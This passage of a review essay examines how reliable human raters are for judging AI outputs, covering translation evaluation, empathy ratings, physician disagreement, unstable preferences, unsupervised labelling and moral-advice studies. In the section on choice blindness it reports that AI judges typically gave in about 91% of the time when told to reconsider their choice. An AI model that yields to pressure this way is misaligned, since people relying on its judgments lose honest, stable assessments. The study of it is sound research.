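The crowd's mistakes were also systematic. One of the human translations from English to German was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could. Professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine. Crowd raters ranked it fifth, and the contest's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd raters favor literal translations, which are easy to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports the same tendency in a newer crowd. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language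 Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and made very few corrections. This looks like a shared bias, which a larger crowd would not have averaged out. Even in 2021, most of the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' ranking better than the contest's human scores did.

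Machine translation has improved much since then, and the remaining errors are harder to spot. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professionals examine English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest without time pressure. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes per passage and marked an average of 4.66 errors, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the contest's raters. Based on the contest's overall scores, eight translations fell into only two reliably different groups. Based on the professionals' scores, they fell into seven.

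Results from a third group suggest that professional training was not the main cause. These in-house evaluators were native Russian speakers with strong English who were not required to have a degree or experience in translation. They followed nearly the same procedure as the contest's raters but took 2.5 minutes per passage and marked 3.34 errors, about two-thirds of the way from the contest's figure to the professionals'. Time and care seem to account for much of the difference, although the employer's screening may have mattered too.

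Marking more errors is an improvement only if the errors are real. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Beyond Prompts* by having three professionals independently annotate each of 600 translations. They used the annotations from two of the three as gold labels and scored everyone else, including the third professional, against those labels.

| Raters | Gold-label errors they found | Marks that matched a gold-label error | Agreement on the better of two translations | Cost per 10,000 passages |
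|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional linguists | 46.8% | 44.3% | 75.3% | $48,920 |
| In-house evaluators | 39.3% | 47.1% | 68.0% | $6,500 |
| Contest raters | 12.3% | 61.9% | 42.7% | not given |
| Three AI models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% | $1,720 |

The contest's raters missed nearly all the errors, but most of those they marked were ones professionals had also marked. An objection from a hurried rater is therefore decent evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is hardly evidence that the translation is sound. Their agreement on which of two translations was better is below 50%, probably because raters who mark few errors leave many pairs tied.

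Adding more hurried raters will help less than their individual detection rate suggests, because they will tend to find the same conspicuous errors. If each found a random 12.3% of the errors, five would together find 1 − 0.877⁵, or 48%, slightly more than one professional, in less than half the time. But the contest's raters caught 26.6% of the serious errors, more than twice their overall rate, so some errors are much easier to see than others.

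The top row of the table also shows that professionals are far from a perfect standard, since one found fewer than half of the errors that another had marked. The combined AI models found more, and a similar share of their marks matched. They agreed with the gold labels on which translation was better less often than the professional did, but they matched the in-house evaluators on that measure at about a quarter of the cost. Agreement rates can't show whether an in-house evaluator would still add information.

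Experts may be most valuable as a source of examples. When Popov and colleagues gave an AI judge hurried sample annotations from the contest, its F1 score, which reflects both errors found and false alarms, fell from 39.3 with no examples to 37.0. Annotations by a single professional barely changed the score. Samples that several professionals had discussed and reconciled raised it, and two of these, chosen to cover many kinds of error, brought it to 44.8.

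Ordinary speakers of a language also notice things that models overlook. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared human ratings with those of four models. In the English-to-Egyptian-Arabic part of the 2025 contest, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Human raters consistently gave these a zero for being in the wrong variety. The models gave them high scores because the translations were accurate, despite an explicit instruction to give a zero.

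People agreed closely here, but agreement was low for nearly all the other languages and kinds of text. On detailed error marking, it was lower for minor errors than for major ones. As translation improves, systems differ mainly in their minor errors, so comparing them depends most on the least reliable ratings. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that a model can replace human raters just because it agrees with them more than they agree with one another. That standard is easy to meet where human agreement is low.

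### When experts judge how someone else felt

In the translation studies, professionals supplied the gold labels, which gives other professionals an advantage. Relying on professionals' labels is reasonable if the question is whether a translation misstates its source. It is less obviously reasonable for judging empathy, as in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). In that study, experts, crowd raters and language models judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. They answered 21 questions from four questionnaires, some established and some new, about matters such as whether the supporter gave advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

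The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating, and 0.60 between the AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that same median rating. The AI's slightly higher score doesn't necessarily mean it outdid the experts, because the median of three ratings is less noisy than a single expert's rating. The crowd was also compared with the median and still did much worse. The AI judge agreed with the experts here, unlike the small judges in Jha's study.

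Crowd raters gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Raising every score by the same amount would do little harm, because a reward model learns only from differences between answers. But the crowd also misread particular replies. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding. For example, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd raters agreed, while the others variously saw validation, understanding and an invitation to say more.

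The crowd raters for one of the four sets of conversations had an hour of training but were still less reliable than the experts. Averaging the crowd's ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level either, as one would expect if the raters shared much of their error.

For one set, the people who had asked for support also reported how understood or cared for they felt. On six questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with these reports more than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support seekers may both simply have rated generously, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had no real insight.

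Even so, the result shows that the right rater depends on what is being judged. Whether a reply contains advice is a fact-tracking judgment, and training helps people make it. Only the person who received the reply can report how it made them feel, while experts and crowds have to guess. A developer should therefore ask counselors whether a chatbot follows good counseling practice, but ask its users whether they feel understood, since on this evidence expert raters would be a poor substitute for them.

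### Why physicians disagree with one another

If experts disagree because some are careless or unusually strict, a developer can replace those raters. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for such raters in 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade recorded whether an AI's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Most answers had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

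The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in grades into three parts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, since some graded a little more strictly than others. Another 15.8% came from the criteria, some of which were easier to meet. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When they removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that physicians' grades were more consistent within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer the specialties from the cases each physician graded.

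The 81.8% includes both disagreement among the physicians and differences between good and bad answers that they agreed about, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. The disagreement rate gives a rough split. For yes/no grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders differ, or about 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. So roughly 60% of all the variation was disagreement about the same case, and about 20% was differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

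The same figures show what more raters could achieve. They imply a correlation of about 0.38 between two physicians' grades of the same case. If each case instead had two separate panels of k physicians, the correlation between the panels' averages would be

k × 0.38 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.38).

This comes to 0.55 for panels of two, 0.75 for panels of five and 0.86 for panels of ten, so adding physicians would make the grades far more repeatable. The averages would approach the shared view of physicians in general, which can still be wrong.

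Averaging the physicians' grades removes noise if they disagree because they are inconsistent, but it hides a real division if they hold different standards. These data can't separate the two explanations because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time, so inconsistency could account for much of the physicians' disagreement.

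### Missing facts and vague questions

Missing or ambiguous information in the health questions stood out as a cause of disagreement among graders. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the questions for two kinds of uncertainty. One kind could have been resolved with more information, and the other arose because medicine itself has no clear answer. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% of those with only medical uncertainty and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

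Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache and gives no other details. One physician may picture a healthy student and approve a plain yes. Another may think of a patient with kidney disease and reject the same answer. They agree about ibuprofen but are grading answers to different questions. By contrast, if the evidence on a treatment is mixed, both physicians may know this and look for that caveat in the answer.

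Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure makes the effect sound smaller than it is. Questions with missing information accounted for 3,420 of the 8,526 labeled cases. If supplying the information lowered their disagreement rate to that of the clear questions, the overall rate would fall from about 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of all disagreements. This is a best case. Nobody rewrote the questions to test it, and questions with missing information may differ from the others in other ways.

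A developer could supply the missing fact ("the patient is 30 and otherwise healthy") or tell raters what to assume. But real users leave things out, and a model trained only on complete questions gets no practice with incomplete ones. For some prompts, it would be better to leave the gap and ask raters whether the answer should have requested more information before giving advice.

The wording of the criteria also matters. The physicians disagreed slightly more over criteria that called for an evaluation than over factual ones, though the wording explained only about 1% of the differences. The contrast was clearer in the empathy study, where the median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.77 on whether a reply offered practical advice, 0.69 on whether it encouraged the other person to say more, and only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Raters can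 point to advice in the text, but they have to infer understanding. The AI judge tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another, so clearer questions may help both human and AI raters.

Choosing questions purely because raters agree on them is risky. Raters would agree almost perfectly about whether a reply contains a question mark, but the answer is weak evidence of whether the reply helped. It is safer to break a vague question into observable parts and then check that the parts still measure what the developer cares about.

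### The same raters, asked again

If raters disagree because some answers are hard to judge, they should disagree about the same answers however the developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students in computer science and 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer of each pair and said how much better it was. The same two students judged each pair in both formats.

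The formats produced similar levels of agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. *JudgmentBench* found that comparisons were much better than rubric scores at recovering a known order of quality. These results are compatible because raters can agree equally often in two formats and still be right more often in one.

But the students disagreed about different answers in each format. The pairs of answers that caused strong disagreement in one format had an overlap of only 0.25 with those in the other, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Individual students were also inconsistent. A student's scores for two answers matched that student's direct choice between them just 60% of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie, and outright reversals made up about 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the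 design of the task than on the answers. They had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student might have focused on accuracy when scoring an answer alone and on tone when comparing two.

However, they did not repeat either format, and people also change their minds when they answer the same question twice. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, went back to experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the experts gave the same score only 37.5% of the time. Every other score had moved by one point, more often up than down. The shares of unchanged, raised and lowered scores are all exact eighths, which suggests a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a single expert score as a gold label. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts may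 come from individual experts changing their minds over time.

Having experts write down their standards for an AI judge to apply may not solve this problem. Lin and colleagues tried something close to this with nine experts, adjusting a small language model to predict each expert's scores. They first gave the model the expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Adding the experts' explanations of particular scores did not help much either.

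Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words, or that the criteria they stated after the original scoring were partly rationalizations. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria. It matched the experts' exact scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time, so it was probably favoring the wrong part of the scale. It matched 36% of their scores for technical validity, which it could judge more directly from the proposal's text. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to copy an expert with written rules than of whether the expert's scores carry information. In the translation work, a few worked examples helped a stronger AI judge, but the experts had first settled their differences with one another.

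A second look can also improve the human ratings themselves. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised an existing list of errors. The list came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and the revised version was better in each case. With an automatic first draft, the improvement required no extra human work. A second pass can catch errors the first one missed, whereas averaging two incomplete lists only gives a more stable estimate of what raters usually notice.

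However, the second reader is no longer independent of the first, much like the raters who shared an AI critique in the small peer-review trial. A developer who wants to know how much raters differ should therefore collect their judgments before letting them see one another's work.

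## Are people reliable judges of what they prefer?

The main reason to trust people's ratings of what they prefer is that nobody else can settle what a person wants, however skilled a model becomes. A translator who rereads a translation may find an error they missed, but someone who looks again at two recipes and picks the other one has not necessarily corrected an error. A rating can still misreport a preference, because people may answer carelessly or form a view on the spot that they would not repeat the next day.

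The study of real chatbot conversations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the clearest examples of people's authority over their own preferences. Before measuring how much users' remarks helped, the researchers used a model to remove remarks that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request for a vegan recipe. Only 47.9% of the remarks passed the filter. The measured benefit therefore doesn't include any gain from learning the wishes that a model would have been least likely to guess.

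People also seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people rated the acceptability of different ways to tailor a chatbot to its user. Methods that rely on users' own ratings or stated wishes averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

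### Labels without people

If a model could predict what people prefer without asking them, their ratings would add no information. Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive wrong answers, later tested with another team how far a model can get with no human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, started from models that had learned to predict text but had no training on human feedback. They gave a model a list of claims to label true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

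score = α × (sum of log P(label | its claim and all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose there are 100 labels. If they are arbitrary, the model can only give each one a probability of 50%, and the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −69. If the labels all follow one idea that the model recognizes, such as helpfulness, it might give each of them 90%, for a sum of about −11. The search therefore favors labels that express a single idea.

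Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. The second part of the score, logical consistency, rules this out by penalizing contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program builds one step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. The program keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, because this helps it recover from a bad start, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

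In one test, the model guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time using its own labels and did no better using the true labels. Five human annotators averaged about 60%. The author's gender is a fact, so this result isn't direct evidence about preferences, but it shows that a model can have a skill that its raters' labels would not bring out.

The second test came closer to measuring preference. The model had to say which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, and the majority vote of four people counted as the correct answer. A model trained on its own labels matched the vote 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from a single crowd rater per pair. A single label mixes the common view with that rater's mistakes and personal leanings, and the vote removes much of both. The model trained on its own labels was therefore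 better at predicting what people in general would say, but the test would have counted a rater who sincerely disagreed with the other three as wrong.

Wen and colleagues designed a third test to make the method fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. When asked only which poem was better, the model scored no higher than chance, because its concept of a good poem did not depend on whether the poem mentioned the sun.

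Finally, the researchers trained two chat assistants based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons that the model had labeled itself, and the other from a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, lower on math and code, and about the same on average. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the result doesn't show which assistant users would prefer. The reward model trained on human labels did better on average than the other one on a standard benchmark.

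Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the method. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with the original settings. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of the method's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65%.

When the training set was small, much simpler methods worked nearly as well as correct labels. On the helpfulness task, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. The model had apparently already learned what people count as helpful and needed little more than the question format. But with training sets more than ten times as large, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the methods without labels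 gained less or nothing.

A model can infer notions that most people share, because its training text is full of them, but it can't infer one person's fondness for the sun. A single sentence from that person about the sun would have solved the poem task, but someone has to ask for it.

A model may also give no sign that human input is needed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no labels for the task, including one related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less computation. They mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value. The methods scored the opinions about as confidently as the math. In another test, the task in the prompt was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the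 methods sorted them by political leaning. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the failure suggests that these methods can miss a preference when another feature of the text is more noticeable.

### What knowing about a person leaves out

A model might be able to infer a person's wishes from what it knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test with 87 people who supplied their past ChatGPT questions and notes about their lives and tastes. For each question, a recent model such as Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with the relevant notes and one without. The researchers kept the pairs in which the notes made the most difference.

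When the models were told to use the notes where appropriate, people preferred the answer written with notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. When the models were told to use personal details whenever possible, people preferred the answer with notes in 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%. An AI judge that could read the same notes predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it favored personalized answers more often than people did.

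A simple model trained on some people's judgments predicted 72.8% of other people's clear preferences. Part of what looked like private preference about when personal details are welcome must therefore be common to many people, though the developers still had to ask some of them to find this out.

Kirk and colleagues also found that a model could predict the preferences of a group much better than those of an individual. Their participants, who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for a collection called PRISM, talked to four models and ranked them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile and own description of their values. Shown the same four conversations, GPT-4o picked the person's favorite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time. Averaged over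 everyone, however, the models' strengths in the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.99. A stronger model than GPT-4o might predict individual preferences more accurately.

Training a model on a person's own ratings helped only a little more than training it on everyone's. On a 100-point scale, a model adapted to each participant's earlier ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the original model, and one trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher. So most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared, including a liking for flattery. People have to convey their individual preferences themselves, but rating a few whole answers seems to be a slow way to do it.

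### When raters defend an answer they rejected

All of this assumes that people know what they chose and why. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested that assumption with a trick that psychologists had earlier used with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had chosen it.

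Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so they missed 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. On the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose the answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

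This striking result is weaker evidence about the original choice than it might seem. The swap happened after participants had chosen, so it could not have affected the recorded preference. Someone who missed the swap may have forgotten the text, skimmed the page or trusted the heading, and could still have had a reason for the original choice.

The reasons participants gave suggest that many of their choices did have a basis. AI raters compared each reason with both answers. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the other answer was on the screen. In 21.0% it matched the displayed answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. So among the missed swaps where the reason matched one of the answers, it matched the original choice 62% of the time.

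The experiment does show that asking people to explain a choice afterward is a poor way to check it, because in about a fifth of the explanations people defended an answer they had rejected. It also shows that developers can't count on raters to notice if a software error reverses their labels.

AI judges have a different weakness. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual choice, and nine almost never accepted this. But when Wu told models that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, they typically gave in about 91% of the time.

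### The same choice on another day

Asking people to choose again tests more directly whether their choices are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

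If people had settled preferences and their errors on the two days were independent, 68% agreement would mean that about one report in five was wrong. The true error rate could be lower, because a switch from a slight preference to "about the same" also counted as a change.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a "non-attitude". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes among PRISM participants who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

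The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a view about. Another 32% were preferences that people seemed to have formed on the spot from competing considerations. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

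These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. Participants also rated several answers side by side, so a greeting may have received a different score because the answers beside it were different.

Hard decisions seem to be the least stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people decided ten times in two weeks which patient should receive a kidney. They changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, and changed them more often when the decision was more difficult.

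People's general wishes seem steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed because the statement was presented as their own, as people readily did in Wu's experiment. But participants could also edit the text, and although nearly half did, most of the changes were small.

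### How much harm unsteady choices do

Random errors in reported preferences shrink the gaps between scores long before they change the order. For example, if raters report the wrong preference 20% of the time, an answer that would win 88% of comparisons if they reported accurately wins 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead shrinks from two points to one, but it remains ahead.

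Wu found this pattern in practice when he trained two small reward models on 160,800 human comparisons with a random share of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger one. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss this change, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

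A smaller gap is harmful when real differences in quality affect the scores little compared with other things. Its size alone does no harm, since doubling every score would restore the gap. When half the labels were reversed, the labels carried no information, and the smaller reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. Picking the answer it scored highest from as many as 64 then brought no improvement, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The top score still kept rising as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores will exceed a typical one even if the scores are meaningless.

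Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest ones. Reversing the clearest left the score gap largely intact, while reversing the closest nearly eliminated it. With the closest reversed, the smaller model and one trained on the original labels disagreed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% with the clearest reversed.

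Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. In Bradley-Terry training, each comparison pushes the two scores apart in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If an answer already leads by three points, the model gives it a 95% chance of winning, so a win produces a push of only 0.05. A win between two equally scored answers produces a push of 0.5, ten times as much. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, it learns most of the finer ones from close calls. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on an obvious pair is even more unexpected and produces a push of 0.95.

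The experiment also exaggerates the errors unsteady raters would make. Wu reversed all the labels on the closest pairs, but people who can't tell two answers apart would still label about half the pairs correctly. Raters would do as much damage only if they shared a bias on close calls, such as picking the longer answer when little else separates the two.

### What people say they want and what they reward

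People favor longer answers, at least when all the answers are short. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants. Before rating anything, participants were asked how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, but not length. They then rated 29,347 answers with a median length of 57 words. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average. Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature the researchers measured.

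Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The researchers first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words as a stand-in for factual content. On average, people's stated priorities had no detectable connection with how much they rewarded these features. But participants who gave a quality higher priority did favor models that other participants had perceived as strong in it. This connection disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

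That makes it hard to conclude that people don't know what they value. Counting capital letters is a poor way to measure factuality, and people can sincerely prioritize factuality without that priority predicting how they respond to capital letters. The measure based on other people's perceptions is also weak, because it describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular answer being rated.

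Participants' specific requests revealed more about their preferences for specific features, such as length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. Someone who wants "helpful" answers may want two sentences or two pages, so a developer has to ask about length directly.

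The reasons people gave for their choices also closely matched how they perceived the answers, but had little connection with the answers' length or format. A person may say that an answer was more informative without realizing that its length contributed to that impression. But participants gave their reasons and described their perceptions at the same time, so a single overall impression may explain part of the match.

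Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much individuals rewarded length, but these were very hard to measure from a median of six conversations per person. When they estimated each person's weights for the measured features from each half of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Adding personal information improved the accuracy of predicting people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. A better model of everyone's pooled ratings, without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. The small gain from personal information fits the small benefit of personal training in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

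### Making preference ratings steadier

Averaging across people works well for preferences they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a study of how people want chatbots to place advertising in their answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, both halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. Individuals may still change their minds often, and averaging would hide a preference that only one person holds.

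To learn what a person wants, a developer could ask them more than once. If each report is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three reports will be right about 90% of the time. Real gains would probably be smaller, since people may remember their earlier answers or be torn between the same considerations each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of questions, which would at least show which kinds of rating are unstable. They leave open how many repeats would be enough.

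Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer may also help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained its predictor only on judgments of "much better" because these had changed less when raters were asked again. However, this discards the close calls, which may be the best source of finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues instead propose giving less weight to partly consistent ratings and excluding those that fail every consistency test. Letting raters express no preference could keep some non-attitudes out of the data, since answers to opinion surveys shift markedly when people can say they don't know.

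The evidence for asking more specific questions is indirect but encouraging. The requests that predicted how people rewarded length were volunteered, and nobody has yet shown that a direct question such as "Was this too long?" would work as well. *DxHF* (2025) proposes making comparisons of long answers more specific by breaking the answers into separate claims and linking related ones, so that raters overlook less.

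Specific questions can also reveal when raters interpret a word differently, which repeating the same question can't. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may give the same rating every time. Separate questions about information and support would expose the difference, provided that raters can judge the two separately. Hosking and colleagues' raters often failed to do this with accuracy and relevance.

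## Do judgments about values survive a gap in skill?

A preference for short answers mostly concerns the person who has it, but a view on whether a chatbot should help a parent read a teenager's messages concerns how people ought to treat one another, so other people also have a stake in the answer. Ratings of values are still partly authority judgments. One argument concludes that they can never become obsolete because people are by definition the source of information about human values, so even a model more skilled than any person couldn't discover a human value that no person holds.

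### What the definition guarantees

The claim is only that a human value is one that people actually hold, which can be true even if people are bad at describing their values or at applying them in a hurry. If nobody would accept an AI's decision as appropriate, even with plenty of time, accurate information and help in thinking it through, then the decision is not in line with human values, however clever the reasoning behind it. A developer can find out whether people accept something only by asking them at some point.

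Even if people are the source of judgments about values, they may not need to be asked often. Voters decide an election, but a good poll can leave little doubt about the result. Similarly, a capable enough model might predict the verdict of a committee that reviews the model's principles, and if the prediction was accurate, the committee's own verdict would add no information. Someone still has to keep checking, because only real verdicts can show whether the predictions are accurate, and because values change. That justifies continuing to sample people's views, but it is a weak reason to collect millions of ratings.

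Giving people "plenty of time and accurate information" also requires choosing what they read and how the arguments are framed, and those choices affect their conclusions. Some people regard their immediate reactions as part of what they value. People's choices can be unstable even without new arguments. If two fair ways of reflecting lead someone to opposite views, it isn't obvious that either is their real view.

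The definition also assumes that the aim is to match what people value. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, consider the alternative that moral questions have correct answers. Most people in a society might then be wrong about endangering the old to protect the young, for example, and a model trained on their ratings would learn the mistake. Ratings of values would be fact-tracking judgments with a shared bias, but no gold label would reveal it. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between dermatologists about whether a mole is cancerous, but moral philosophers have no such test. A majority vote improves on a single rater only if raters are right more often than not, and a developer would have no way to check that.

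### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

Several studies appear to show that models reason about morality better than professional ethicists, which might suggest that ordinary raters have little left to teach them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4 one example of Appiah's style and had it write its own advice. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None knew which advice came from the model.

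Some raters scored the advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and the two sources received similar scores. Others chose the more useful of two pieces of advice and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The ethics experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result is compatible with no preference.

Usefulness to a reader is different from moral correctness, and nobody followed up to see how the advice worked out. Related studies have similar limits. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style. Meincke and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated a later model's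 advice as more correct than the Ethicist's, but those ratings still measure only how correct the advice seemed to the raters.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Appiah's own explanation is that the model is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If so, its advice is a good guide to prevailing opinion, and readers may like it for that reason.

Human judgments are the only evidence in these studies that the model did well, so the studies can't show that human judgments of values are obsolete. They do suggest that people may prefer a model's moral advice to an expert's. People also care who is advising them. In a larger experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues found that people chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when its source was hidden and 46.8% when it was labeled. They call this an aversion to algorithms. It may be a bias, but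 someone could also reasonably want moral advice from a person who has to live with moral choices.

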